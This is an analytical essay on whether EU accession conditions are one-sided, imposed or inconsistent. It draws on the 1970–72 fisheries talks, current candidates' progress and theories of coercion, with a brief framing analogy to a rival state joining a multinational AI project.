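# Charges that EU accession conditions are one-sided and imposed, and what they suggest about a rival's entry to a joint AI project

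## How a country joins the EU, and what candidates object to

Accession is the process of joining the European Union, which has 27 member states. A candidate must adopt the acquis, the whole body of EU law in force, and meet political and economic conditions that the existing members wrote. In return it gets a vote, access to the single market and a share of the EU budget. Croatia was the most recent country to join, in 2013.

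Academics and the governments of candidate countries have long complained that the EU's accession conditions are non-negotiable, that the EU imposes them, that they change along the way and that they fall harder on some countries than on others, above all on Turkey. If several states set up a joint project to develop the most advanced AI and offered a rival such as China entry in stages, China's government would also face conditions written by others, and it might object in much the same words.

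### From application to treaty

Montenegro, a country of about 600,000 people on the Adriatic, is the candidate closest to entry, and its route shows how the process works. It applied in 2008. Article 49 of the EU Treaty allows any European state to apply if it respects the Union's values and is committed to promoting them (European Union, 2016, consolidated text). The application goes to the Council, made up of ministers from the member governments, which then asks the European Commission, the EU's executive, for an Opinion. The Commission sends the applicant a questionnaire on every policy field and judges the answers, along with other information, against the Copenhagen criteria.

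The European Council (1993), the summit of the members' heads of state or government, set those criteria in June 1993, when it promised membership to the countries of Central and Eastern Europe that wanted it. A candidate needs stable institutions that guarantee democracy, the rule of law, human rights and the protection of minorities. It also needs a functioning market economy that can cope with competition inside the Union. Finally, it must be able to take on the obligations of membership, which in practice means the acquis. The leaders added that the Union's own "capacity to absorb new members", which no candidate controls, was "also an important consideration".

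If the Opinion is favourable, the European Council can make the applicant a candidate, and the Council can later open negotiations. Both decisions need unanimity, according to the European Parliament's *The Enlargement of the Union*. The members must also agree unanimously on a negotiating framework, which sets the ground rules for talks with that country. Montenegro reached this point in 2012.

The next step is screening, in which the Commission and the candidate go through national law field by field, or "chapter" by chapter, to see how far it is from EU law. There are currently 33 chapters (older frameworks list 35, because they add one for institutions and one for leftover issues), and since 2020 the EU has grouped them into six clusters. After screening, the Commission recommends either opening talks on a chapter directly or first setting opening benchmarks, which the candidate must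 meet before those talks can start. The number of opening benchmarks varies a good deal between candidates. Subotić and Cvetanova (2025), in *Reining in the Enlargement Vetoes*, a paper for the Belgrade think tank CEP, note that Montenegro and Serbia each faced more than a dozen. Albania, which started later under a revised method, had none beyond a set of reform roadmaps.

Negotiation on a chapter has a narrow scope. The candidate submits a position, and the EU adopts a common position that usually contains closing benchmarks, according to the European Commission's *Steps towards joining*. The objective is for the applicant to adopt the acquis "in its entirety", according to the Commission's *From EU Membership Application to Accession Negotiations* (2022). This leaves the two sides to discuss money and transitional arrangements, under which certain rules phase in gradually. The EU also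 keeps passing laws during the talks, and a new member must implement the acquis "as it stands at the time of accession", according to an EU statement to North Macedonia published by the news agency MIA.

Two chapters, one on the judiciary and fundamental rights and the other on justice, freedom and security, have interim benchmarks that a candidate must meet before the members will close any chapter. Montenegro was the first candidate to meet them and Albania the second, according to WeBalkans' *Albania one step closer to the EU after meeting fundamentals benchmarks*.

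When every government is satisfied with a candidate's progress in a field, they provisionally close the chapter. The Council of the EU's *Enlargement* (2026) reports that they closed taxation and regional policy with Montenegro on 19 November 2026. That brought the total to 25 of 33, according to The Brussels Times' *Montenegro nears EU accession goal as two more negotiation chapters closed* (2026). No chapter is final until the two sides agree on all of them, and the EU may reopen a closed one.

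The last stage is the accession treaty, which sets out the terms of entry, transitional arrangements, financial terms and any safeguard clauses. The European Parliament must consent by a majority of its members, and the Council must approve unanimously. The candidate and all the member states then sign the treaty, and each ratifies it under its own constitution, by parliamentary vote or referendum. Between signature and entry, the candidate may speak in EU bodies but not vote. In November 2026 the Commission described work on Montenegro's treaty as "well underway". Member governments had started to discuss the treaty's safeguard clauses a few days earlier, according to a headline carried with The New Union Post's *2026 Enlargement Package is one of the most ambitious ever* (2026).

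### Where one state can stop the process

A veto is the power of one member state to stop a step that needs unanimity, and accession has many such steps. *EU enlargement momentum risks falling victim to veto power* (2025), a commentary from the Brussels economics think tank Bruegel, puts the number of opportunities for a veto during the negotiations at more than 150. Subotić and Cvetanova find at least 49 for each member state between the opening and closing of talks, or 1,323 across all 27. The Swedish Institute of International Affairs' *EU adopts negotiating frameworks for Ukraine and Moldova* gives a figure of more than 70 steps for the chapter benchmarks alone. The totals depend on what one treats as a separate decision, so none deserves much weight as a precise figure. On any of these counts, a candidate needs the consent of every government dozens of times.

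A bilateral dispute can become an obstacle to membership. In 2024, Montenegro's parliament adopted a resolution on Jasenovac, a concentration camp run by Croatia's wartime fascist regime. Croatia condemned the resolution and then blocked Montenegro from closing the negotiating chapter on foreign, security and defence policy, so Montenegro closed three chapters in that round instead of the planned four. Other vetoes have more to do with the accession criteria. Eight member states, which together have about 11% of the EU's population, have held up one of Serbia's clusters of chapters since 2021, even though the Commission has repeatedly found that Serbia met the benchmarks for opening it. Several of the eight cite democratic backsliding and Serbia's failure to align with EU foreign policy.

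Most of these vetoes do not come from the Treaty. Article 49 requires unanimity for the Council's decision on the application, and every state must ratify the terms at the end, but it sets no voting rule for the steps in between. In *A Europe that Acts* (2026), a paper for the Institut für Europäische Politik in Berlin, Zoran Nechev and Nikola Dimitrov (a former foreign minister of North Macedonia) argue that unanimity spread to those steps through political habit. On this view, the members could instead use a qualified majority, which normally means 55% of the member states with 65% of the population. Bruegel is less sure of the legal route, since the Treaty clauses that let members switch from unanimity to majority voting do not apply to enlargement. But that difficulty arises only if the law requires unanimity for the intermediate votes, which Nechev and Dimitrov deny. Either way, the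 members would have to agree to give up the vetoes, and some do not want to because they fear being outvoted on a candidate they think unready.

The members have already relaxed the unanimity rule for setting a candidate back, but a single government can still block a candidate from advancing. If a candidate backslides, newer negotiating frameworks allow a "reversed" qualified majority, under which a proposal to halt or undo its progress stands unless a qualified majority votes against it. The proposal can therefore stand even if several governments object.

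### The candidates in December 2026

The Commission reviewed nine candidates, plus Kosovo, in its annual package of 4 November 2026 (The Brussels Times, *EU candidates accelerate, but stark contrasts persist in accession progress*, 2026). Four of them are moving quickly. Montenegro hopes to close its last eight chapters by the end of the year. Albania has opened all its clusters and reached the closing stage.

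Ukraine and Moldova became candidates in June 2022 and formally began talks in June 2024, but Hungary then kept them from opening a single cluster of negotiating chapters. Jozwiak's *With EU Door Finally Open, Ukraine And Moldova Look To Race* reported that this block ended on 15 June 2026, after Hungarians had elected a new government. By 13 October both countries had 24 of 33 chapters open, according to The New Union Post's *Ukraine and Moldova are 9 steps away from the EU final stage* (2026). In late November the 27 ambassadors agreed to open the last two clusters, but only after Hungary had withdrawn another veto, Moldova Suverană's *Pas important pentru parcursul european al R. Moldova și Ucrainei* reported. The New Union Post, in *The month of truth for historic 2026 of EU accession is here* (2026), expected December to bring more openings or closures for the four leading candidates.

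The rest have stalled, for different reasons:

- **Serbia** has opened 22 of 35 chapters and closed two. The Commission found no substantive progress in the past year. The Student List, a student-led movement, won the election in October 2026, and its government may put accession to a referendum.
- **North Macedonia** formally opened talks in July 2022 but has not opened a cluster. It has yet to pass constitutional amendments that Bulgaria demands.
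- **Bosnia and Herzegovina** got a decision to open talks in March 2024. The Commission now describes it as "increasingly disengaging".
- **Turkey** applied in 1987, became a candidate in 1999 and began talks in October 2005. It has opened 16 of 35 chapters and closed one, and the talks have been at a standstill since 2018.
- **Georgia** is, in the Commission's phrase, "a candidate country in name only". Its own government shelved the talks in 2024.
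- **Kosovo** applied in December 2022 but cannot become a candidate while five member states refuse to recognise it as a state.

### Five different charges

Critics of this process often combine several complaints. Separating them is useful because evidence that would settle one may be irrelevant to another.

| Charge | What critics claim | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No negotiation of the rules | Candidates must accept laws that they had no part in writing | The European Commission expects an applicant to adopt the acquis "in its entirety" |
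| Imposition and hegemony | The EU gets consent by leaving no acceptable alternative, or by making its own rules seem normal or right | In the IEP paper, Nechev and Dimitrov object to members using enlargement "to impose a solution to a bilateral dispute" |
| Moving goalposts | The EU adds or raises a condition after the candidate has borne the cost of an earlier one | North Macedonia changed its name to end a Greek veto, and then met a Bulgarian one |
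| Double standards | The EU treats relevantly similar cases differently, without a reason that would apply to both | Turkey has closed one chapter since 2005; Montenegro began talks in 2012 and has closed 25 |
| Second-class membership | New members get fewer rights than existing ones | Bruegel warns that entry without full voting rights would create "two-class membership" |

Some of the critics' examples are weaker evidence than they look. Turkey's record is evidence of a double standard only if Turkey and Montenegro were alike in the relevant ways. The European Parliament attributes the freeze in Turkey's accession talks to a dramatic decline in the rule of law there, and also lists the dispute over Cyprus.

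None of the five objections implies any other. A club could set rules that no applicant may alter, have an impartial office apply the same tests to everyone, and grant full membership to all who pass. Its terms would be entirely one-sided but consistent. Another club could negotiate everything with each applicant, yet discriminate by granting one country long exemptions that it refuses to a similar neighbour. A third could keep its conditions fixed throughout the process and still admit new members without giving them a vote.

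In practice, a remedy for one charge can give rise to another. The Brussels Times' *EU enlargement standoff* reported that Anton Hofreiter, a member of the German parliament, has suggested that new members might give up their veto for a time so that enlargement does not slow down. Emerson and Blockmans (2025), of the Brussels think tank CEPS, propose a status of "Nominated Member State" for a country that is ready but lacks unanimous support. The country would have full access to EU policies and funding, and observer status without a vote until the members agreed. This would soften the effect of a hostile veto, but the country would have to follow rules it could not vote on, possibly for years. Simply switching to majority voting in the middle of the talks avoids this problem, but it does not help a candidate whose complaint is that it cannot negotiate the acquis.

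### Whether a charge is true, and whether people believe it

Countries can believe a charge against the EU even when the EU has a good case against it, as happened in 2006. EU leaders were discussing the Union's "absorption capacity", and some countries outside the Union were alarmed that it might become an extra criterion for joining. *European Council says EU “absorption capacity” is not a criterion*, a column by Riccardi in the Brussels news bulletin Agence Europe, said that people saw the idea as a covert way of closing the door. The leaders specified that it was not a new criterion, and the text supported them, because the same consideration had been in the Copenhagen conclusions since 1993. Still, the worry had some basis, because a candidate can reform its courts but can't control whether member states think the Union is full, and such a condition is easy to use as an excuse.

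A charge can also be accurate without driving a candidate away, if the candidate's government still expects to join. Croatia blocked a Montenegrin chapter over a resolution about history, but Montenegro went on reforming and closed many more chapters.

Repeated vetoes weaken that expectation. Nechev and Dimitrov write that candidates have learned that "even substantial reforms may not be rewarded", and Subotić and Cvetanova say that candidates "reasonably fear" misuse of the process by individual members. These analysts want the voting rules changed, and one is a former minister of a country that two vetoes held back, so their judgements do not measure opinion across the candidates. Treaties, benchmarks and comparisons between similar cases can show whether a charge is true. Finding out whether people believe it requires polls, government statements and, above all, evidence of what those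 governments do when the next difficult reform is due.

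## Rules that candidates cannot negotiate

The EU agrees that candidates cannot negotiate its law. In *Understanding Enlargement*, a 2007 brochure, the European Commission warned that the word "negotiation" "can be misleading". It explained that accession talks deal with the "conditions and timing" of a candidate's adoption of EU rules, which then ran to about 90,000 pages, and that the rules themselves "are not negotiable". Candidates' governments describe the talks the same way. Albania's foreign ministry, in *About Negotiations*, explains that a candidate negotiates over how it will write EU law into national law and apply it, but not over the EU law itself.

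The principle dates from the first enlargement. CVCE, a Luxembourg research centre on European integration, traces it to the Commission's opinion of 29 September 1967 on the applications from Britain, Ireland, Denmark and Norway. The acquis has grown a good deal since then. *In 1955, Britain had the chance to shape the future EU* (Goldsmith and Farrell, 2018) puts it at 30,000 pages in 1970 and 80,000 in 2018. Page counts are a crude measure, since the Commission had already counted more than 80,000 in 2007, but today's candidates clearly have to accept much more than Ireland did.

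### What is left to bargain over

Most of the bargaining is about transitional arrangements and money, and existing members ask for delays too. *National Interests, State Power, and EU Enlargement* (Moravcsik and Vachudova, 2003) describes the terms for the countries that joined in 2004. Their farmers had to wait for equal subsidies and their workers for free movement, and existing members capped EU payments to each entrant at 4% of its GDP.

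Lasting exceptions are rare and usually small. Sweden's accession treaty of 1994 lets shops there go on selling snus, a moist tobacco placed under the lip, although EU law bans its sale in every other member state. Malta's treaty of 2003 lets it restrict second-home purchases by EU citizens who have not lived there for at least five years. Each exception protects something that matters a lot locally and has little effect on the other members.

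Sometimes the members grant an exception without calling it one. In its 1970–72 accession talks, Norway wanted to keep its farm subsidies permanently. A third of the country lies north of the Arctic Circle, and its farms averaged five hectares, compared with eleven in the member states. In *Attacking the Sacred Cow*, a history of the talks, Allers recounts that the members refused a permanent exemption but let Norway go on subsidising milk and some other products under the label of transport costs. Norway's agriculture minister was content, saying, "Call it what you want, I call it permanent exemptions".

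### The fisheries policy of 1970

The best-known case of a rule that applicants had to accept without having helped to write it is the common fisheries policy. On 30 June 1970 the six members of the European Communities, the EU's predecessor, opened accession talks in Luxembourg with Britain, Ireland, Denmark and Norway. Later the same day, the agriculture ministers of the Six agreed the outline of a policy that would give fishing boats from every member state equal access to the waters of all the others. (Goldsmith and Farrell put the decision at nine in the morning, but Allers places it after the opening session.)

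The applicants caught far more fish than the members did. *The Developing Common Fisheries Policy of the European Community* (Sandberg and Hall, 1972), a US government leaflet, put the annual catch of the Six at 2.1 million tons and that of the four applicants at about 5 million, half of it Norwegian. On those figures, the applicants would have landed about 70% of the enlarged Community's catch. Patrick Hillery, Ireland's foreign minister, spoke of 60% of the fisheries in the enlarged area, and Goldsmith and Farrell write that the applicants possessed over 80% of the fish. These figures may well measure different things, but on any of them the policy opened the applicants' waters more than the members'.

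Geary, in *Ireland's EEC Enlargement Negotiations and the Common Fisheries Policy, 1970-1972*, traces the fisheries policy to French lobbying in the early 1960s, after France's fish imports had risen from 95,000 tons in 1957 to 242,000 in 1962. The Commission had made formal proposals by 1968, and the Six argued over them for two years. The Six had not invented the policy to trap the applicants, but the timing of the agreement was deliberate. The Commission and France wanted the policy in place early enough to count as part of the acquis, which the applicants would have to accept. Geary calls the attempt "unscrupulous".

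The applicants expected a common fisheries policy but did not act together. In March 1970 a British MP asked the government to invite Norway, Denmark and Ireland to a conference on fish stocks and fishing limits. The minister refused, partly because the six member states had "not yet reached agreement on a common fisheries policy", according to Hansard (1970), the record of Parliament's debates. By July Britain was asking the Six to postpone the policy until the applicants could join the discussions, as a speaker recalled in Hansard (1971). In September West Germany, with Dutch support, suggested that the Six consider letting the applicants help shape the policy. France objected, and the other members sided with it.

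The Council then told Ireland that applicants had to accept every decision that the Six took "until the end of the negotiations", and could solve any difficulty only through "transitional measures and not by amendments of the existing rules". So it made no legal difference whether the ministers had agreed the policy before or after the talks opened. They adopted the detailed regulation in October 1970, and it came into force on 1 February 1971.

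### What the applicants could still change

Over the next year the applicants got the Six to postpone equal access near the coast for longer, and in wider zones, than the Six had first offered. Geary's account gives the successive offers, and CVCE's *Outcome of the negotiations with the applicant countries* (1972) reproduces the final terms.

| Date | Coastal zone that a member could reserve | Duration |
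|---|---|---|
| October 1970, as forecast by the agriculture commissioner | 3 miles, for people who depended on coastal fishing | Five years, with a possible extension |
| June 1971 | 6 miles; 12 miles in some parts of Britain, Denmark and Norway, and nowhere in Ireland | Ten years for the 6-mile zones; five for the 12-mile zones, and then a Council decision |
| November 1971 | 6 miles; 12 miles in more of Britain and on one stretch of the Irish coast | A single period of ten years, with a review |
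| Final terms, 1972 | 6 miles; 12 miles in listed areas, including Ireland's north and west coasts and nearly all of Norway's | Until 31 December 1982, and then a Council decision |

Britain, Ireland and Denmark settled in December 1971. Allers dates their deal to 12 November, but the Community's declaration on fishing rights, which Geary cites, is from 12 December. Norway held out until January 1972 and got the longest 12-mile zone, from the Soviet border to Egersund, near the country's southern tip. France, although already a member, also got 12-mile zones around Brittany and part of Normandy.

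The Six formally kept their principle by leaving the article on equal access in the regulation, but they made a large concession in the accession terms, which let members depart from it for ten years. Geoffrey Rippon, who led the British delegation, called this a de facto permanent exemption, and Allers reports that fisheries was the only field in the negotiation where the Community abandoned its position. Rippon had helped to bring this about with a forceful speech on 29 November 1971, in which he argued that the policy was not part of the real acquis because everyone knew that the Six had rushed it to a partial conclusion just before the talks began.

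From June 1971 Ireland proposed keeping the existing 12-mile limits and letting the enlarged Community write a new fisheries policy. The Commission called this a non-starter because the Six had needed about a decade to agree on the first policy, and nobody could be sure that ten members would agree on another within a reasonable time. Geary still thinks the four applicants might have got the Six's policy shelved if they had acted together, but they wanted different things. Denmark, with its large fleet, liked most of the policy, and Norway wanted a special deal. Britain backed the Irish plan for a while but lost interest as it won more concessions for itself.

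Sir Con O'Neill, Britain's chief official negotiator, concluded from the talks as a whole that what mattered was to get in, so the only possible approach to the acquis was "Swallow the lot, and swallow it now". According to Goldsmith and Farrell, he thought that almost every Community policy was a compromise between the members' conflicting interests, and that reopening one because an applicant had a good argument could undo the whole compromise. But on fish, the British pressed for changes until the end of 1971 and got many of them.

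### Norway's refusal

Norway's fisheries minister, who came from one of the industry's organisations, resigned two days before the government signed the accession treaty on 22 January 1972. The special protocol on Norway recommended that the Community's institutions take account of Norwegian fishing after 1982, and it mentioned a longer exemption as a possibility. The minister wanted a legally binding guarantee. Some member governments had promised that the Community would never abandon Norway's fishermen, but this did little to reassure people who expected the large states to overrule a small one whenever it mattered.

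On 25 September 1972 Norwegians rejected membership in a referendum, with 53.5% voting against. Fishing was one of several reasons. Farmers, urban intellectuals, the radical left and some conservative Christians all campaigned for a "no", and many Norwegians disliked the idea of a "union" so soon after independence and the German occupation. The government had also waited until it knew the terms before it recommended entry, which gave its opponents a long head start. Allers counts both the result of the talks and the way the Six had reached it among the causes. Opponents could point to the decision of 30 June 1970, when the members had made a rule about fish without listening to one of the world's largest fishing nations.

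The Six had granted Norway fishing protections along nearly its whole coast for ten years, and Norwegians still voted against joining. A longer guarantee might have changed the result, but the campaign involved so many separate grievances that it is hard to tell.

### Why most applicants accept

Most countries that finish accession talks join. Moravcsik and Vachudova explain their willingness to accept unfavourable terms by "asymmetrical interdependence", an idea they take from the international relations scholars Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye. The side that gains more from an agreement, compared with going it alone, has more to lose if the talks fail, so it will concede more to save them. Suppose that membership is worth 100 to an applicant and 10 to the existing members. If the members make a demand that leaves the applicant 30 worse off, the applicant still gains 70 by joining, so it accepts.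 The members would refuse a demand that made them lose 30, because they would end up 20 worse off than with no deal.

The real figures are lopsided too. Moravcsik and Vachudova put the combined national income of the ten countries then next in line at 3–5% of that of the fifteen members, about the same ratio as Mexico's economy to that of the United States. They cite a 1997 forecast of long-term gains of €23–50 billion for the new members and about €10 billion for the old. If the entrants' income was 5% of the members', their gain relative to income was roughly 46 to 100 times as large. (This is rough because the forecast may not cover exactly the same countries.) The members would also gain some 100 million consumers, and they had little to fear from competition in industrial goods because trade in those was already almost free.

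On this account, a country bargains well if it can credibly walk away. In the 1950s the Netherlands stood to gain most per head from the customs union its own foreign minister had proposed, and it made the largest concessions. France got almost everything it wanted because its parliament might have refused to ratify. Norway's long 12-mile zone fits the same pattern, since the Six knew by the summer of 1971 that Norwegian voters might say no. In a longer version of the article, Moravcsik and Vachudova compare the rounds of enlargement by size. The 1973 entrants had income equal to 20% of the existing members', while no other group listed had more than 8%, so the concession on fish went to the largest group of applicants.

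The theory fits the fisheries negotiations less well. Moravcsik and Vachudova write that in every round the members stripped away the applicants' special demands "one by one", but on fisheries each offer was better than the last. Their description does fit Britain's budget terms, which left a relatively poor country paying in far more than it got back.

They also explain the resentment. Governments that make most of the concessions feel they bargained badly, but they had to concede so much only because membership was worth so much to them. If this is right, anger at the terms is poor evidence that a country has lost by joining. But gaining from membership does not show that the terms are fair, since a very thirsty person also gains from buying water at a very high price. The gain from joining also depends on how bad it is to stay outside while one's neighbours join, which affects whether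 a candidate accepts freely.

### The argument from lack of voice

The complaint about fairness has three premises:

1. A candidate must obey the acquis.
2. It had no voice in making the acquis.
3. Rules are unfair to those who must obey them without having had a voice in making them.

If all three are true, the acquis is unfair to candidates. Defenders of the EU have a reply to each.

They can answer the first premise by saying that any club has rules and nobody has to join. A country accepts the duty to obey when it chooses to enter, much as a tenant accepts the terms of a lease. The comparison is imperfect because a candidate has to adopt EU law before it enters, and it can spend years doing so without ever becoming a member. A country that stays out may also have to follow EU rules. When Norway was considering its application in the 1960s, legal experts there called a looser association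 undemocratic because the country would have to adopt most Community policies without influencing them. Allers notes that the agreement governing Norway's relations with the EU since 1994 has the same defect.

The second premise is true of some countries and only partly true of others. Britain could have had a voice, because the founding states invited it in 1955 to the talks that led to the European Economic Community. It sent a civil servant, Russell Bretherton, with instructions to agree to nothing. Bretherton reported home that if Britain committed itself firmly, "we can make this body into anything we like". So Britain had less reason to complain in 1970 that others had written the farm policy. Poland and Estonia, which were under Soviet control in 1955, had no such chance, and Montenegro was not an independent state until 2006. A country gains the right to speak in EU bodies after signing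 an accession treaty, but by then it has already accepted the existing laws.

The third premise is too strong. Everyone is born under laws that earlier generations made, and few people think a speed limit is unfair to a driver who was not alive when parliament passed it. Lack of voice must therefore combine with something else to make a rule unfair. Two further replies help show what that might be.

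The acquis binds existing members as well as candidates, so member governments have a reason to keep its rules tolerable. This gives candidates some protection even without a vote. It works well for something like food safety, but badly where the same rule has very different effects on the two sides, as equal access to fishing grounds did in 1970. Moravcsik and Vachudova, who on balance defend the EU's requirements, concede that some rules suit the entrants' economies poorly and that the older members had half a century to get used to laws that entrants must adopt at once. They add that on a few matters, chiefly the rights of ethnic minorities, the EU has asked candidates to meet standards that its members never set for themselves.

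The 1970–72 talks offer good evidence for the other reply, O'Neill's point about compromises. British and Irish negotiators threatened to reconsider their own agreements if Norway got too favourable a deal on fish. The Dutch agriculture minister, Pierre Lardinois, expected lobbyists to exploit any precedent, and France feared for the common farm policy, which had already caused one serious crisis among the members. If every entrant could reopen every law, enlargement would probably stop, which would hurt the later candidates most. This justifies leaving old bargains alone, but it is a much weaker reason for striking a new one while applicants are waiting to join. In 1970 the Six could have waited, though they might then never have got a fisheries policy that suited them as well.

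A narrower version of the third premise still holds after these replies. A rule is unfair to entrants if its makers knew it would mainly burden entrants and chose not to consult them when they could have. Equal access to fishing grounds fits this description, but most of the acquis does not, because the members wrote it to govern themselves, often long before the present candidates applied. A complaint about a particular rule is therefore stronger than the general complaint that candidates must accept 90,000 pages of other people's law.

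### What a later vote is worth

Defenders of the EU also reply that entrants get a vote on future law. Ireland and Norway disagreed about the value of that vote. Irish officials believed they could get the fisheries policy revised once they had a seat in the Council and a commissioner. The Norwegians thought it safer to get their exemption before joining, because afterwards they would need the other members' consent.

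The voting rules give the Norwegians a good deal of support. To change an existing law, a new member must usually first persuade the Commission, which alone can propose most EU legislation. It then needs a qualified majority, and Montenegro would contribute only one government and about 0.1% of the EU's population. Taxation and some other matters require unanimity, so a government that is already a member when a tax law is proposed can block it alone. A government that joins after the law passes needs every other member's consent to repeal it, even though its vote counts for as much.

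A member's vote gives it more leverage when the existing arrangement expires on its own, as the EU's long-term budget does every few years, when the members have to agree on a new one. Moravcsik and Vachudova (2002), in *Bargaining Among Unequals*, expected the countries about to join to use this leverage. Acting together, the entrants would be able to block decisions that needed unanimity and some that needed only a qualified majority, and they were almost certain to want an end to the older members' financial advantages. Once they had joined, they could hold up the next budget, whereas as applicants they had no way to force the members to pay them more.

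The fisheries terms of 1972 also had an end date, but this one worked against the entrants. Their exemption from the rule of equal access would lapse on 31 December 1982 unless the Council decided otherwise. In January 1983 a Council regulation kept the reserved zones and let every member extend them to 12 miles along its whole coast, and the members have renewed the arrangement ever since. Britain, Ireland and Denmark thus got more as members than they had as applicants, as the Irish had predicted. Their votes were probably not the only cause, since coastal states around the world had by then claimed 200-mile zones, which made a 12-mile limit look modest. Norway's fishermen would very likely have kept their coastal waters too if Norway had joined, but nobody could guarantee that in 1972.

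## Whether the terms are imposed, and whether the EU is a hegemon

A country can gain a great deal from joining the EU and still have little choice about joining. Scholars of enlargement disagree about how often this happens. In *European Union Conditionality*, Agné (2009) compared the words they use. Geoffrey Pridham saw "no element of coercion" in the EU's democratic conditions, while Philippe Schmitter called "the deliberate use of coercion" the hallmark of conditionality in general. Agné found that none of the scholars had argued for their choice of word over the alternatives.

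### Offers, threats and baselines

Philosophers usually start from the difference between an offer and a threat. In the encyclopedia entry *Coercion*, Kiener defines a threat as a proposal to make people worse off if they don't comply, and an offer as a proposal to make them better off if they do. A robber who demands money at gunpoint makes a threat, and an employer who promises pay for work makes an offer. Many theorists hold that only threats coerce, because a threat takes options away and an offer adds one. By this test EU membership is an offer, because Montenegro would remain a non-member if it turned membership down.

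The test depends on what "worse off" is compared with. The American philosopher Robert Nozick called this point of comparison the baseline. In a 1969 article, he imagined a slave owner who beats his slave every morning but one day promises to skip the next beating if the slave performs some task. This is an offer compared with what normally happens, but a threat compared with what morality requires, which is no beatings and no slavery. Nozick used whichever baseline the recipient prefers, so he counted it as a threat. Critics doubted that the recipient's preference should determine the baseline. The philosopher Alan Wertheimer allowed for several baselines and thought the choice depends on what is at issue, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*.

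For most accession conditions, the two baselines lead to the same conclusion. Few people think a country has a moral right to join a club just because it wants to, so requiring it to reform its courts first takes away nothing it was entitled to. Bilateral conditions are harder to classify. The EU has told the Western Balkan countries since 2000 that they can become members. If that promise entitles a candidate to move forward once it meets the common criteria, then Bulgaria was threatening to withhold something owed to North Macedonia when it demanded changes to the country's constitution. Bulgaria could answer that the promise always depended on every member's consent. That is legally true, but a member can still use its veto unfairly.

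The baseline also moves as a candidate advances. A country that already receives EU money or has chapters open is worse off if the EU takes these away. The newer negotiating frameworks let the members halt or undo a candidate's progress, so they contain threats as well as offers.

People also disagree about whether the word "coercion" covers legitimate threats. On what philosophers call a moralised view, only illegitimate proposals are coercive. An employer coerces a worker by threatening to fire her unless she sleeps with him, but not by threatening to fire her unless she does her job. On a non-moralised view, legitimate threats can be coercive too, so a police officer who tells a gunman to drop his weapon coerces him and is right to do so. Two people could therefore agree on every fact about how the EU got a candidate to reform its courts and still disagree about whether it used coercion.

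Some philosophers think that offers can coerce too. David Zimmerman describes a person who offers someone a badly paid job while preventing them from finding work elsewhere. Joel Feinberg describes a millionaire who will pay for a child's life-saving treatment only if the mother has sex with him. The millionaire did nothing to make the child ill, but Feinberg thinks the offer coerces the mother because her only alternative is unacceptable. A critic of the EU who follows Feinberg has to show that a candidate could not tolerate staying out, and one who follows Zimmerman must also show that the EU helped to make staying out so bad.

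### The case that candidates choose freely

Agné reduces the argument for free choice to two premises: an action is voluntary to the extent that the actor has alternatives, and every applicant can choose not to join. Norway has turned membership down twice. Slovakia under Vladimír Mečiar and Croatia under Franjo Tudjman failed for years to meet the EU's conditions. The EU did not send troops or threaten the new members from Central and Eastern Europe with sanctions. A country that stays out loses only the future benefits of membership.

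The weak point is the second premise. Norway is rich and secure, so its ability to refuse is weak evidence about Latvia, which joined in 2004. Russia, which had once occupied Latvia, was next door and objected to Latvia's treatment of its Russian minority. Agné thinks that staying out of the EU would also have hurt Latvia's chances of joining NATO. In Romania, GDP per head fell from $2,313 in 1989 to $848 in 1992 (at current prices), so by the time the EU announced its membership criteria in 1993, Romanians had strong reasons to accept them.

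Agné compares such countries to a patient who needs a company's drug to survive. The company, like a robber, can demand "your money or your life." Its offer improves the patient's prospects, while the robber's threat worsens the victim's, but the patient has no more choice than the victim. So it isn't enough for defenders of the EU to show that membership would improve a candidate's present situation.

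The comparison also helps the EU's case, because the drug company did not cause the illness. The EU did not create Latvia's fear of Russia, and Romania's economy had collapsed before the EU set its conditions. Most people would judge a company that sells a badly needed drug by whether its price is fair, and the EU can similarly be judged by whether its conditions were fair. Moravcsik and Vachudova think that most of the conditions were good for the candidates, since they included independent civil services, better courts and closer supervision of financial markets. They point out that the post-communist countries that reformed fastest also grew fastest and had the smallest rise in inequality. That is only a correlation, and the countries best placed to reform may have been the best placed to grow anyway. Moravcsik and Vachudova also concede that candidates had to divert scarce money from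 health and education to carry out rules that mostly regulate business.

### The case that the EU coerces them

The opposite argument starts from Agné's definition of coercion, under which A coerces B when A makes B do something that B would not have done without A's requirements. Candidates have clearly made changes of this kind. Latvia long refused full citizenship to many members of its Russian minority and gave way only gradually. Eastern European countries quickly abolished the death penalty despite considerable public support for it. In 2006 Bulgaria shut down two nuclear reactors at Kozloduy because the EU required it, although about 75% of Bulgarians and a majority in parliament seem to have opposed the closure.

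One could object that each country chose membership as a package, so disliking one part of it doesn't make the choice involuntary. Agné replies that the unwanted reform can't be separated from membership, since a government can escape the reform only by giving up the membership it wants. People may also have changed their minds. Slovakia began to comply after Mikuláš Dzurinda replaced Mečiar, and some of Dzurinda's supporters presumably wanted the reforms for their own sake. Agné would settle this by looking at people's reasons. By that test, the EU coerced Latvians if they still opposed citizenship for the minority and gave way only in order to join, but not if they had come to think the minority deserved it.

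The more serious problem is that the definition is too broad. Agné notes that the EU has changed its own institutions and voting rules to make room for new members, so on this definition the candidates coerced the EU. A shop would also be coercing its customers, since it gets them to hand over money they would otherwise have kept. Coercion in this sense is part of almost any bargain, and finding it in accession shows only that the candidates gave something up. Agné concludes that compliance can be coerced and voluntary at once, and that researchers should measure the balance case by case.

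A charge that the EU imposed a reform holds only if the candidate did not want the reform and had no acceptable alternative. The EU is to blame for the lack of an alternative only if it helped to cause it.

### Go-it-alone power

The EU might worsen a country's alternatives by existing. Agné points out that a country outside the EU must deal with one large bloc, whereas without the EU it could bargain with its neighbours separately and play them off against each other. The American political scientist Lloyd Gruber built a general theory around this possibility, which he calls go-it-alone power.

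Gruber (2001), in *Globalization and Political Conflict*, describes a group of states that would gain from an open market even if nobody else took part. Once they go ahead, no state can return to the old situation, in which every country restricted access to its market. The other states can then choose only between joining, which they regard as bad, and exclusion, which is worse.

Suppose a state has a payoff of 10 before its neighbours integrate. They form a common market, investors move to countries inside it, and the state's exporters face tariffs that their competitors no longer pay. Its payoff falls to 6, but it would get 8 by joining. Nobody has threatened the state, and it applies because 8 is better than 6. Yet it ends up 2 worse off than before the market formed, and it can't get back to 10 unless the neighbours dissolve the market.

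The same decision to join can arise in quite different situations, as these invented figures show:

| Situation | Before | If it stays out | If it joins | Why staying out became worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple gain | 10 | 10 | 12 | It did not |
| Go-it-alone power | 10 | 6 | 8 | The neighbours integrated |
| Pressure with a net gain | 10 | 6 | 12 | The neighbours integrated |
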